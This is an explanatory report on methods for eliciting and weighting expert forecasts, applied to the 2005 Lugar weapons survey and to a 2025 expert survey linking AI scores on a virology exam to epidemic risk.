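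Rowe and Wright counted the studies that compared Delphi with a simple average of answers, taken either from a separate group or from the same panel's first round. Delphi was more accurate in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. It was more accurate than ordinary meetings in five studies and less accurate in one, again with two ties. Their earlier review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), found no consistent evidence that Delphi outperforms other structured group methods.

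These tallies don't show how much accuracy improved. Researchers reported a significant gain from round to round in only five of the 12 favourable studies, and two of the five may describe the same data. The other seven gave partial support. In one, Delphi improved predictions of when an event would happen but not whether it would. If that held for AI, the method would help more with predicting when models will reach a test score than with predicting whether harm will follow, though a single study is weak evidence. In another of the seven, panels became more accurate over the rounds on questions in their own field and less accurate on questions outside it.

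Researchers also tended to test Delphi on students, often with almanac questions such as the diameter of Jupiter, and to use simplified versions that left out the written reasons. Experts may respond differently to feedback. Rowe and Wright think researchers may have underestimated the method because they tested it on novices.

The full procedure is slow. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) estimate that a typical three-round study takes three to four months, which is one reason they test language models as simulated panellists. An American assessment of five nuclear plants, published in 1990, involved several hundred experts and took several years.

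### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol is a modified Delphi method named after its main steps: Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate. Murray and colleagues use it to estimate AI risks. The experts study the questions, make private estimates, see how their answers compare with the others', and discuss the differences with a facilitator. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the facilitator averages these. The discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings and bring out evidence, and the experts don't have to reach agreement.

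For each quantity, the expert answers four questions:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best estimate?
4. How confident are you that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

Earlier research found that people are less overconfident when they have to choose their own level of confidence. The facilitator then stretches or shrinks each range to a common level, usually 80%, so that the experts can compare them. If *b* is the best estimate, *l* the lowest value, *u* the highest and *m* the stated confidence in per cent, the adjusted range runs from

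*b − (b − l) × 80/m* to *b + (u − b) × 80/m*

An expert who gives a best estimate of 20 and is 60% confident of a range from 10 to 40 is assigned an 80% range from about 6.7 to 46.7. The expert can change this range in the second round if it doesn't reflect what they believe.

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the method by asking 76 people 14 questions about what monitoring programmes on the Great Barrier Reef would measure in the following months, such as water temperature, the coral trout catch and the density of a coral-eating starfish. They randomly assigned the participants to eight groups, which discussed the questions by email. Of the 58 people in the second round, 45 changed at least one answer. Thirteen of the questions resolved, but the one on stranded turtles did not, because the agency changed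 how it collected the data.

The group averages almost always beat the individuals, and the second round improved both individual and group judgements. Hemming and colleagues found no clear link between performance and participants' professional or demographic background, so they could not have used credentials to pick the best forecasters in advance.

Some of the corrections were basic. On the starfish question, one participant had entered 60 starfish per survey tow by mistake and changed it to 0.6. Another had misjudged the reef's location and lowered their estimate to 4. The true figure was 0.14. Two of the questions were also ambiguous, even though the agencies collecting the data had reviewed them for clarity. In a one-off survey, these errors would have stayed in the average.

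Because all eight groups had the discussion, the study can't separate the effect of discussion from the effect of thinking twice. This matters because Rowe and Wright describe Delphi experiments in which people who reconsidered without any feedback did at least as well as those who received it. The reef study also concerned routine measurements with a historical record, which are much easier to estimate than how often an AI model would help a terrorist. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* describes the use of IDEA to predict whether scientific findings will replicate. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* reports that in early studies IDEA performed well relative to prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes.

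### Why agreement is not accuracy

Delphi panels usually converge, but a narrow spread of final answers doesn't show that the panel is right. Experts can converge because someone produced good evidence or because outliers gave in. In an experiment by Rowe and Wright, some people saw only the group's average between rounds, and others saw only the reasons behind the estimates. Those who saw the average changed their answers more, but only those who saw reasons tended to become more accurate when they changed their answers.

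Further rounds don't necessarily help either. In one study that Rowe and Wright review, accuracy rose until the third round and then fell. They advise against adding rounds to force a consensus when experts have good reasons to disagree. Hemming and colleagues criticise the International Union for Conservation of Nature and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change for telling expert groups in their policies to reach consensus, with little or no advice on how to do it.

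The method used to combine experts' answers can also make a divided panel look confident. Suppose one expert is 90% confident that a quantity lies between 0 and 10, and another is 90% confident that it lies between 90 and 100. Averaging the ends of their ranges gives a group range of 45 to 55, which both experts consider unlikely. Averaging their probability distributions instead gives one peak near 5 and another near 95, so the disagreement stays visible.

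*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports how well averaging the ends of experts' ranges performed in 33 studies where the experts had also answered questions with checkable answers. In 18 of them, the combined ranges missed the truth so often that a statistical test would reject them as inaccurate at the 5% level, and in nine of those, at the 0.1% level. Hemming and colleagues used this kind of averaging in their reef study, so users of IDEA should check whether the group's range is too narrow when experts disagree.

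### Cooke's Classical Model

The Classical Model measures how well each expert judges uncertainty and gives more weight to those who do it well. To measure this, researchers ask the experts *seed questions* as well as the study's main questions. The seed questions come from the same field, and the experts don't know the answers, but the researchers have them or will soon get them. Roger Cooke and colleagues proposed the model's scores in 1988. *Out-of-Sample Validation for Structured Expert Judgment of Asian Carp Establishment*, for example, used the model to assess whether two species of invasive carp would establish themselves in Lake Erie.

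For each question, an expert typically gives three values: one that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and one that it has a 95% chance of falling below. These divide the possible answers into four intervals with probabilities

*p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05)*

After *N* seed questions, the researchers count how often the truth fell into each interval. The observed shares are *s = (s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄)*, and the gap between *s* and *p* is

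*I(s, p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)*

The calibration score is the probability that an expert with accurate ranges would show a gap at least this large by chance:

*C = P(χ² ≥ 2N × I(s, p))*

Here *χ²* is a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of intervals. *C* is therefore a p-value. A high score means that the answers are consistent with the expert's stated probabilities, and a score near zero means that they almost certainly aren't. (Colson and Cooke prefer to call it "statistical accuracy", because engineers tend to think that "calibration" means adjusting the experts' answers.)

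Because good calibration doesn't make a forecast useful, the model also scores information, which is higher when an expert concentrates probability in a small part of the plausible range. If *rᵢ* is the share of that range covered by interval *i*, the information for one question is

*K = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ)*

Researchers average *K* over the seed questions. For quantities that span several orders of magnitude, they measure the shares on a logarithmic scale. An expert's weight is proportional to *C × K* if *C* reaches a cut-off, and zero otherwise. Researchers choose the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions.

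Suppose two experts answer ten seed questions whose answers could plausibly fall between 0 and 100. On every question, Ana gives a range of 20 to 80, Ben gives a range of 40 to 60, and both give a median of 50.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Observed shares, *s* | (0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1) | (0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3) |
| Answers outside the 90% range | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| *2N × I(s, p)* | 0.89 | 15.0 |
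| Calibration, *C* | 0.83 | 0.002 |
| Information, *K* | 0.23 | 1.15 |
| *C × K* | 0.19 | 0.002 |

For Ana, the gap is 0.2 × ln 2 + 0.8 × ln(0.4/0.45) = 0.044, and multiplying by 20 gives 0.89. Ben's ranges are about five times as informative as hers, but his calibration score is less than 1/400 of hers. He would get about 1% of the total weight, or none with a cut-off of 0.05.

With only ten questions, the calibration score is coarse. An expert whose ranges catch all ten answers, with five above the expert's medians and five below, scores 0.55, lower than Ana, because accurate 90% ranges should miss about one answer in ten. Differences of this size mean little, but the score is good at identifying experts like Ben, who are common. Colson and Cooke's *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* reports that fewer than a third of individual experts were statistically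 accurate across 33 applications of the model between 2006 and 2015. In the typical study, the best expert's calibration score was about 890,000 times the worst expert's.

### Testing the weights on new questions

The 33 studies each had a panel of four to 21 experts and used seven to 17 seed questions. In 32 of them, the weighted combination beat the equal-weight one on the seed questions, which is unsurprising because the weights were set using those same questions. To test the weights on new questions, Colson and Cooke calculated them from 80% of each study's seed questions, tested them on the remaining 20%, and averaged the results over every possible split.

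On this test, performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, a result with a probability of about 0.001 if the two were equally good. Measured by the product of calibration and information, the performance-weighted combination typically scored 3.36 times as high as the equal-weight one on the questions used to set the weights, but only 1.44 times as high on new questions. Results in individual studies ranged from less than half the equal-weight score to more than seven times that score.

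The performance-weighted combination's advantage came from being roughly twice as informative as the equal-weight one on new questions. Its calibration was lower, at about 75% of the equal-weight value. Colson and Cooke consider this loss small, because calibration scores within a single panel commonly differ by several orders of magnitude. Narrower ranges help a company that wants a single best guess, but a developer setting a danger threshold may care more about the cases where the truth lies outside the range, and equal weights did slightly better there.

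Before this study, critics had disputed the model's record. Clemen (2008) left out one seed question at a time and predicted it with weights based on the others. Performance weights did better in nine of 14 studies, which is not a statistically significant advantage. Lin and Cheng applied the same method to 28 studies and found a significant advantage, but it was no longer significant when they extended the analysis to 40 studies.

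Cooke replied that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weights. He imagines two experts forecasting coin tosses, one who gives heads an 80% chance and another who gives it 20%. After five heads and five tails, they have equal weight and their combined forecast for heads is 50%. If one tail is left out, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one. The combined forecast for heads rises to 68%, so the omitted tail gets only a 32% chance. Leaving out a head has the opposite effect, so the test always shifts the weights towards the expert who gave the omitted toss the lower chance.

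The argument is sound, although Cooke is defending his own method. Eggstaff and colleagues (2014) also found a significant advantage for performance weights in 62 earlier studies, using every possible split of the seed questions. They measured how close the median came to the truth, a simpler test that Clemen had proposed, and the performance-weighted combination was closer in 74% of predictions. The 75 million predictions reuse the same few thousand answers at most, so their number adds much less certainty than it seems to.

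All these tests use experts' performance on some seed questions to predict their performance on others. Experts who do well on one set tend to do well on another from the same field. The tests can't establish whether those experts also do well on the questions each study was designed to answer, because the answers to those rarely become known.

### Forecasting tournaments

Tournaments also select people by performance, but from a much larger pool and with questions that all resolve. Organisers write questions with a deadline and fixed rules for settling them. Participants, who may be experts or members of the public, give probabilities and can usually update them as news comes in. When the questions resolve, the organisers calculate Brier scores, which they can use to pick the best forecasters and combine their answers on new questions.

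The best-known example is the five-year tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project won it, having selected its superforecasters from more than 3,000 people by their record rather than their credentials. Colson and Cooke point out that this amounts to giving 98% of participants a weight of zero. They count the tournament as support for performance weighting, but note that its questions concerned current events rather than scientific or engineering quantities.

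In an earlier project published in 2005, Tetlock compared specialists in politics with people from other fields on questions that resolved within one, three or five years. The specialists struggled to do better than the outsiders. They also struggled to beat simple extrapolation from past frequencies when forecasting changes in leadership, policy or economic conditions. The study did not find that experts are no better than chance, although people often cite it as proof of this.

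That project included a small exercise with a much longer horizon, whose forecasts could not all be scored until 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues report the results in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. In 1988, 13 forecasters gave probabilities that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would become a declared nuclear power within five, ten and 25 years. In 1997, 34 forecasters did the same for a similar list and also judged whether 40 borders or states would change through war, negotiation or secession. People counted as experts on a topic if they said they had worked on it professionally. There were four experts on nuclear proliferation in 1988, and 11 on proliferation and nine on borders in 1997.

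| | Experts | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: average Brier score | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Nuclear weapons: forecasts above 50% that proved wrong | 23% | 45% |
| Nuclear weapons: forecasts below 50% that proved wrong | 2% | 4% |
| Borders: average Brier score | 0.097 | 0.092 |
| Borders: forecasts above 50% that proved wrong | 24% | 27% |
| Borders: forecasts below 50% that proved wrong | 9% | 10% |

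On nuclear weapons, experts outperformed non-experts by 0.40 standard deviations, and they also beat a formula supplied in advance with the rate at which countries would go nuclear. They raised fewer false alarms and missed fewer real cases. On borders, non-experts did better by 0.08 standard deviations, a difference that was not statistically significant. Professional knowledge therefore helped with one slow-moving political question but not another, even though the exercise and instructions were the same. Knowing their field may not be enough to make virologists or security researchers good forecasters.

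Only three countries on the lists (India, Pakistan and North Korea) became declared nuclear powers, so the experts' lead rests on few events. The significance tests count the same question at three time horizons as three separate results. Forecasters could answer only in steps of 10%, and 65% of all answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the small samples and hurried procedure. They also chose questions that they thought forecasters had a reasonable chance of answering well.

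Here too, combining enough forecasts produced an answer that beat both the average individual and the extrapolation from past frequencies at every horizon. A more elaborate formula did better than simple averaging at five and ten years, but slightly worse at 25. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that forecasters hold different pieces of useful information about the near future, which the formula can exploit, but that their disagreements about the distant future are mostly noise.

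The study also revealed a problem with how people extend risks over time. If an event has a constant probability *f* in each period, the probability that it happens at least once in *T* periods is

*1 − (1 − f)ᵀ*

A 10% risk in each five-year period compounds to 41% over 25 years. Most of the forecasters who gave an initial risk of 10% or more raised it too little for longer periods. An expert panel on AI could therefore give quite different answers depending on whether someone asks about the risk per year or the risk by 2050, and asking both questions would reveal the inconsistency.

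Forecasters can have a good record on catastrophes just because they gave low probabilities and none happened during the period. In 1997, the proliferation experts gave an average chance of 5% that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, compared with 13% among the others. No one did, so the experts scored better, but they would have scored worse if someone had. For such questions, Tetlock and colleagues recommend the *logarithmic score*, which penalises a forecaster by −ln *f* when an event with stated probability *f* occurs. It is harsher than the Brier score on people who dismiss a danger that turns out to be real. If a disaster happens, a person who gave it 1% gets a penalty of 4.6, twice the 2.3 for one who gave it 10%, while their Brier scores differ much less, at 0.98 and 0.81.

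### Finding seed questions for AI harm

Weighting experts by performance requires test questions that are close to the real subject and whose answers will be available soon. For the Great Barrier Reef, monitoring programmes supplied most of the answers within about seven months. AI harm has no comparable source. Murray and colleagues point out that the absence of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on some estimates, but it doesn't provide ten separate questions on which to score an expert.

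Researchers would have to use seed questions about earlier steps in the chain from a test to harm, such as how a new model will score on a benchmark, how many novices will finish a laboratory task, or how many ransomware attacks a government agency will record next quarter. Skill at answering these may not carry over to predicting harm. In the long-range study, the value of expertise differed even between two topics within world politics, which have much more in common than a benchmark score and an epidemic do.

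Rowe and Wright recommend weighting experts equally because researchers seldom have enough data to rate every expert, and good past performance may have been luck. They add that where detailed records exist, a statistical model may forecast better than any expert. By this argument, performance weights are easiest to calculate where people need them least. The weights are also unstable when there are few seed questions, since removing one question can change an expert's calibration score by a factor of three or more. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, call the method "fairly demanding".

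Equal weights also have a drawback, which is that less accurate experts get as much influence as more accurate ones. A panel on AI risk could reasonably keep equal weights and still ask seed questions, whose answers are already known to the people running the exercise, to check whether its members' 90% ranges contain close to 90% of the answers. AI developers are well placed to supply such questions because they hold unpublished test results that outside experts haven't seen. They could score the experts the same day, before relying on their judgement in a release decision.

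## The 2005 Lugar survey of weapons experts

*The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) published forecasts by 85 specialists about nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological weapons over the next five and ten years. Both periods have ended, so this is one of the few sets of expert probabilities for the catastrophic misuse of a technology that can be compared with events. Richard Lugar, who chaired the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, had created a programme with Senator Sam Nunn to secure and destroy Soviet weapons, and he hoped the survey would help governments strengthen such work.

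### The panel and its forecasts

Lugar sent the survey to 132 people in late 2004 and early 2005, hoping for at least 50 replies. He chose experts whose opinions he valued, from the left and the right, including several dozen from abroad. He left out serving administration officials. The 85 who replied included former defence secretaries, a former director of the CIA and the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had left the wartime atomic bomb project. Lugar published their names without linking them to their answers, and he warned that the survey was not a scientific poll.

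The survey had 21 questions and a single round. For eight of the questions, respondents gave the probability of an attack as a single number. The nuclear questions covered "an attack involving a nuclear explosion occurring somewhere in the world", whoever carried it out. The biological and chemical questions covered a "major" terrorist attack that "inflicts numerous fatalities". The radiological questions covered a terrorist attack "that affects a major portion of a city" using a dirty bomb, which scatters radioactive material.

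| Type of attack | Five years: mean | Five years: median | Ten years: mean | Ten years: median | Brier score of the ten-year mean if no attack occurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 16.4% | 10% | 29.2% | 20% | 0.085 |
| Biological | 19.7% | 10% | 32.6% | 20% | 0.106 |
| Chemical | 20.1% | 15% | 30.5% | 15% | 0.093 |
| Radiological | 27.1% | 25% | 39.8% | 40% | 0.158 |

In his summary, Lugar added that the answers suggested a combined risk of "as high as 50%" over five years and "as much as 70%" over ten. The survey did not include a question about combined risk.

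### Whether Ghouta counts

When the ten-year period ended in early 2015, nobody had used a nuclear weapon, and no biological attack or dirty bomb had come close to what the questions described. The chemical question is harder to settle. Insurgents in Iraq set off truck bombs carrying chlorine in 2006 and 2007, but the explosions killed far more people than the gas did. In August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States and many other governments blamed the Syrian army, while Syria and Russia blamed rebels.

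Ghouta was a major chemical attack with numerous fatalities, so whether it counts depends on what "terrorist" means. The survey doesn't define the word, but another question asks whether "terrorists" or "a government" would be more likely to carry out a nuclear attack, which treats the two as alternatives. On that reading, an attack by the Syrian army doesn't count. If rebels were responsible, the attack probably does count, and including it raises the Brier score for the chemical forecast from 0.093 to 0.483.

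The combined forecast of 70% is even more ambiguous. The summary containing it refers to an attack on "a city or other target somewhere in the world", without limiting this to terrorism. The forecast scores 0.09 if Ghouta counts as a hit and 0.49 if it doesn't. The case for not counting it is stronger, because the summary was describing answers to questions about four underlying risks, three of which were limited to terrorism. *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Booker, Baxter and Scouras, 2024) states that none of the attacks has occurred since 2005, but doesn't discuss Ghouta.

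### What one quiet decade can show

A Brier score of 0.085 for the nuclear forecast looks respectable beside the 0.25 for answering 50% to everything, but when nothing happens, the lowest forecast always wins. A more useful comparison is with a crude rule based on the past. By the start of 2005, 59 full calendar years had passed without a nuclear attack. Laplace's rule of succession, which begins by treating every possible yearly risk as equally likely, gives the chance of at least one event in the next *m* years, after *n* years without any, as

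*m / (n + m + 1) = 10 / (59 + 10 + 1) ≈ 14%*

That would have scored 0.02. The experts' median of 20% wasn't far from this rule, but their mean was about twice as high.

The mean also flatters the individuals behind it. For any group forecasting the same event,

*average individual Brier score = Brier score of the mean forecast + variance of the forecasts*

The experts disagreed widely, so their average score was worse than 0.085. Four of the 79 who answered the ten-year nuclear question gave a probability of 100%, and each received the worst possible score, 1.

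If no event during the decade counts as an attack, the combined forecast of 70% implied a 30% chance of that outcome, whereas a sceptic's forecast of 10% would have implied a 90% chance. The outcome therefore favours the sceptic's forecast by three to one, and someone who found the two forecasts equally plausible in 2005 should now give the higher one a probability of 25%. The evidence on the nuclear forecast alone is weaker and favours a sceptic who had said 3% over the experts' mean by only about 1.4 to one.

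Booker and colleagues call the experts' predictive ability poor and argue that, given the absence of attacks, the vast majority should not have given probabilities much above 10%. A single outcome is too little evidence for that conclusion. In a calculation they offer only as an illustration, they treat the spread of answers to the ten-year nuclear question as a starting belief and update it on the absence of attacks, which lowers the mean only from 29.2% to 23.2%.

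### The forecast that clearly failed

Respondents also estimated how many countries without a working nuclear weapon would acquire one. The median answers were two within five years, four within ten and six within 20. Bunn (2018), in *For Security's Sake*, counted nine nuclear-armed states, the same number as 30 years earlier. North Korea first tested a bomb in 2006, so at most one country acquired a weapon in the first ten years, and none has since.

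Of the 77 experts who answered the ten-year question, 69 expected two or more new nuclear states. For the 20-year period, which ended in 2025, 60 of 63 did. Nearly all the forecasts were too high, many by a wide margin, which is much stronger evidence of a shared error than the absence of attacks. This is only one outcome, and a different decision in Iran could have added a country, but the total would still have been far below the medians.

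The proliferation specialists in the long-range study by Tetlock and colleagues did better than Lugar's respondents on a similar subject. They judged candidate countries one at a time, and most answers were zero. Lugar's respondents were asked for a total, which may have encouraged them to extrapolate from a general sense of alarm without working out which countries would build a bomb. The two panels also differed in other ways.

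### Who was on the panel

Booker and colleagues object that Lugar and his staff picked people they already knew, so the results represent a circle of prominent figures rather than the whole profession. They also doubt that anyone on the panel was an expert in all the subjects. Nearly everyone answered nearly every question, so some of the forecasts of biological attacks must have come from people whose expertise was in missiles or diplomacy.

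Surveying more experts chosen in the same way would not have removed a shared tendency to worry. According to Booker and colleagues, the journalist Carl Bialik argued in 2005 that arms experts gain prominence and funding when a risk looks greater. They also report that the philosopher Michael Huemer later suggested that security experts are people who were already concerned about security threats. In the survey, 66 of 84 respondents thought their country spent too little on preventing proliferation, and none thought it spent too much.

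There were sceptics at the time. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) says that several bioterrorism scenarios that shaped American planning in the early 2000s ranged from highly exaggerated to "hysterical". It cites two books by Milton Leitenberg, from 2004 and 2005, that had already made this argument. Lugar does not name Leitenberg among the respondents.

Biases can push estimates of such risks up or down. Recent, vivid events make similar ones seem more likely, and the experts answered about three years after the attacks of 11 September 2001. But people also let their hopes affect their forecasts, and they may dismiss an attack because nothing like it has happened before. Booker and colleagues list both memorable events and wishful thinking among the biases that a survey should try to reduce. Without the experts' reasoning, nobody can tell how much each bias affected the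 attack forecasts, although the answers about new nuclear states suggest that the panel leaned towards alarm.

### Vague words and round numbers

The survey didn't define "major" or "numerous", so two experts who gave different probabilities may have had different attacks in mind. Booker and colleagues also criticise the percentage scale, which doesn't suit people who think in orders of magnitude. An expert who believed the risk was one in 10,000 could have written 0.01%, but the form didn't prompt for answers that small, and the published charts put every answer above zero and below 10% in the same bar.

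Many respondents seem to have answered 50%. On the ten-year nuclear question, 13 of the 79 answers fell between 50% and 59%, compared with one in the forties and one in the sixties. Some people say "fifty-fifty" when they mean they have no idea. If all 13 answered 50% for that reason, excluding them would lower the mean from 29% to about 25%.

The median answers for five and ten years were mostly consistent with each other. If the yearly risk is constant, a 10% risk over five years becomes 19% over ten, which is close to the median nuclear and biological answers. The radiological medians also fit fairly well. But the chemical median was 15% for both periods, which implies no added risk in the second five years. Slightly different groups answered the two questions, but that is unlikely to explain the whole discrepancy.

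At least one of Booker and colleagues' criticisms does not hold up. They find no significant difference between the five-year and ten-year means for the same kind of attack, but this analysis treats each mean probability as the share of people answering yes to a yes-or-no question. That assumes the widest possible spread of answers for that mean, which makes real differences harder to detect. When they instead estimate the individual answers from the charts, the ten-year forecasts are significantly higher.

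### How four risks became 70%

Lugar cautioned that the four risks were not independent, so nobody could calculate the combined risk just by compounding the separate averages. He then gave the figures of 50% and 70% without showing how he reached them. Booker and colleagues could not reproduce them from the means or medians, though compounding the medians as if the risks were independent comes close. For ten years, it gives

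*1 − (0.80 × 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.60) ≈ 67%*

and for five years it gives 48%. Using the means instead produces 80% and 61%.

The risks were probably connected, since a group able to obtain and use one of these weapons might well manage another. Such a connection makes the combined risk lower than the formula suggests. Without any assumption about how the risks are related, the chance of at least one attack could be anywhere from the largest single risk to the sum of all four, capped at 100%. For the ten-year means, that range is 40% to 100%. Asking the experts for the combined probability would have shown what they believed.

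People who cited the survey soon began to leave out its caveats, and often did so. Booker and colleagues found 119 documents that cited it between 2005 and mid-2023, and classed only 14 as critical of its methods or results. Of the 94 that quoted specific values, just 14 mentioned how widely the answers varied. The environmental foundation Bellona reported in a headline a 70% chance of a nuclear terrorist act in the next decade, although the 70% was an upper figure that covered four kinds of weapon.

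### Whether prevention changed the odds

Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist and one of the respondents, had made a bolder forecast in 2004. He wrote that, without significant new preventive measures, terrorists were more likely than not to explode a nuclear bomb within a decade. He bet colleagues $51 against $49 that it would happen by the end of 2014, and lost. In *Nuclear Terrorism*, Allison (2018) defends the estimate by comparing it to a coin with a 51% chance of heads. He argues that a single toss landing tails is little evidence about the coin, and he thinks it would take a lifetime of decades without such an explosion to prove him wrong.

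He is right about one toss, but he exaggerates how long it would take to test the forecast. The survey's forecast implies a 49% chance of a quiet decade, while a rival forecast of 5% per decade implies a 95% chance. Each quiet decade would therefore shift the odds towards the rival by 0.95/0.49, or about 1.9 to one, and four would favour it by about 14 to one. Testing the very small yearly risks that experts have attached to AI and epidemics would take much longer.

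Allison's other defence is that the warning may have prompted action that prevented an attack. He points out that governments removed all weapons-usable nuclear material from more than a dozen countries, and shut down or converted over 50 civilian reactors that had run on highly enriched uranium. American forces and their allies killed or captured most of al-Qaeda's leaders. These measures plausibly lowered the risk, and they are better evidence than the mere absence of an attack because the reactors and uranium shipments can be counted. They still don't show that anyone would otherwise have built a bomb. The foiled plots he cites, an airliner bombing and a car bomb in Times Square, involved ordinary explosives.

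This defence is weaker for Lugar's panel than for Allison's written forecast. Lugar asked the experts how likely an attack was, not how likely it would be if governments did nothing more, so their answers should already have allowed for the prevention they expected. The defence therefore works only if governments did more than the experts expected. This is possible, since nearly half the panel thought that international efforts had gone backwards in 2004. Booker and colleagues found little direct evidence that the survey changed minds or policy, so it probably contributed little to any extra prevention.

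Allison later put the chance of a nuclear terrorist attack by the end of 2024 at 51% or higher. He thought North Korea's growing arsenal and the collapse of nuclear cooperation with Russia had raised the risk again, but he described the estimate as a gut feeling and admitted he might have "slipped from analysis to advocacy". No attack occurred in the second decade either. If the chance of an attack was 51% in each decade, the chance of two decades without one was 24%.

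Experts who want credit for prevention can give two probabilities in advance, one if governments take specified measures and one if they don't. In his 2004 forecast, Allison gave only one of the two, and he didn't say how much prevention would be "significant". The bets, as he describes them, didn't depend on whether governments took preventive measures.

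## The virology test that experts tied to epidemic risk

Lugar asked his panel how likely an attack was, but not what would make it more or less likely. Twenty years later, the Forecasting Research Institute, which applies forecasting methods to policy questions, asked experts to estimate the risk of a deadly epidemic if AI models achieved specific results and if they didn't. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti et al., July 2025) reported their answers. By then, a model had already achieved one of the results, several years before most of the experts expected it.

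### The survey

TIME reported that the institute questioned 46 experts and 22 superforecasters between December 2024 and February 2025. It recruited the experts from the faculty of leading molecular biology laboratories, members of the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, attendees of workshops on AI and biosecurity, and researchers at think tanks. Twenty-seven of the experts said they had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 11 in biosecurity only and eight in laboratory biology only. Their expertise was therefore closer to the survey's subject than that of many of Lugar's respondents.

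For the main question, the experts estimated how likely a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people would be in 2028. They then estimated this again for 13 scenarios, in each of which AI had shown a particular capability in the first quarter of 2026. In one scenario, AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a written exam about laboratory problems. In others, AI gave strong long-form answers to questions about biological threats, or enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus.

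According to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, the median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year at baseline and 1.5% if AI matched the top team on the VCT. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

The median was 1.25% for the scenario in which AI enabled half of all non-experts to synthesise influenza. So the experts considered a written test result at least as alarming as the practical ability it is supposed to indicate. The two medians are close, and the difference may be noise. Some experts may also have reasoned that a model as good as a top team would help trained scientists as well as novices. But if a test matters because it indicates what people can do in a laboratory, direct evidence of what they can do there should count for more.

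### What the virology test measures

SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, developed the VCT with the Center for AI Safety. The test has 322 questions about practical virology, many of which ask why an experiment has gone wrong. SecureBio says the questions cover knowledge that people usually pick up by doing the work, including how to interpret images. They cover techniques that could be used for good or harm, but leave out plainly hazardous material.

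Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on the test's questions in their own areas of expertise. In April 2025, SecureBio reported that OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of the virologists on questions in their own specialities.

The survey's condition concerned the best of five teams, so beating individual virologists didn't settle whether o3 had met it. The institute and SecureBio therefore ran another study to score teams, and found that o3 matched the top one. They also thought models had probably met the condition about long-form answers.

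| | Date | VCT score |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists, on their own specialities | 2025 | 22.1% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.5, before release | April 2026 | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | about 54% |

GPT-5.5 was the second model, after Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, to outscore every expert who had taken the test. The figure for its successor comes from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. Scores have risen by about ten percentage points since o3, but the experts gave a forecast for only one level of performance, so their answers don't show whether a model that scores 54% is more dangerous than one that scores 44%.

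A score can also understate a model's knowledge, because models refuse some questions. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) describes an example from a different test of hazardous biological knowledge. GPT-Rosalind-6, which OpenAI offers only to approved organisations, has the same weights as OpenAI's main model, GPT-6 Astra, but declines fewer requests. Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and scored 63.3%, while GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% and scored 78.3%. OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer. This raises GPT-Rosalind-6 from 78.3% to 85.0%, above the 80% that OpenAI uses on this test as an indicative threshold for High capability.

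### Whether experts who missed the date can judge the consequence

Most participants expected AI to match the top team only after 2030, but o3 did so about two months after the survey closed. The superforecasters made the same mistake despite their good record on geopolitical questions. Some publicly released models had outscored individual virologists many months before SecureBio could confirm it, possibly while the survey was still open.

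In the experts' defence, the date depends on how fast AI improves, which few virologists study, and the VCT's results were unpublished at the time. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, one of the survey's co-authors, was testing models on the exam, but TIME reports that the forecasters didn't know this. Biologists and biosecurity researchers are better placed to judge the consequence, which depends on what prevents people from causing epidemics today.

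The mistake about the date still weakens the forecast of the consequence, because it suggests that many experts misunderstood what it would take to pass the test. Experts who thought a pass was years away may have imagined a model with many other abilities too, such as guiding a beginner through hands-on work or noticing when a user has misreported a result. If a model passes without those abilities, the 1.5% forecast would be about a more capable model than the one that passed.

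An expert who expected AI to pass the test in 2032 and was told to assume a pass in early 2026 would infer that AI was advancing much faster than expected. That expert might reasonably have raised the forecast of the risk in 2028 because more powerful models would follow. This reasoning holds up better, as AI did advance faster than the experts expected. The increase from 0.3% to 1.5% therefore isn't a measure of the danger from the test result alone.

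The two figures also imply how unlikely the experts considered an early pass. Let *q* be the probability that AI would meet the condition by early 2026, and *r* the epidemic risk if it didn't. For a consistent forecaster,

*0.3% = q × 1.5% + (1 − q) × r*

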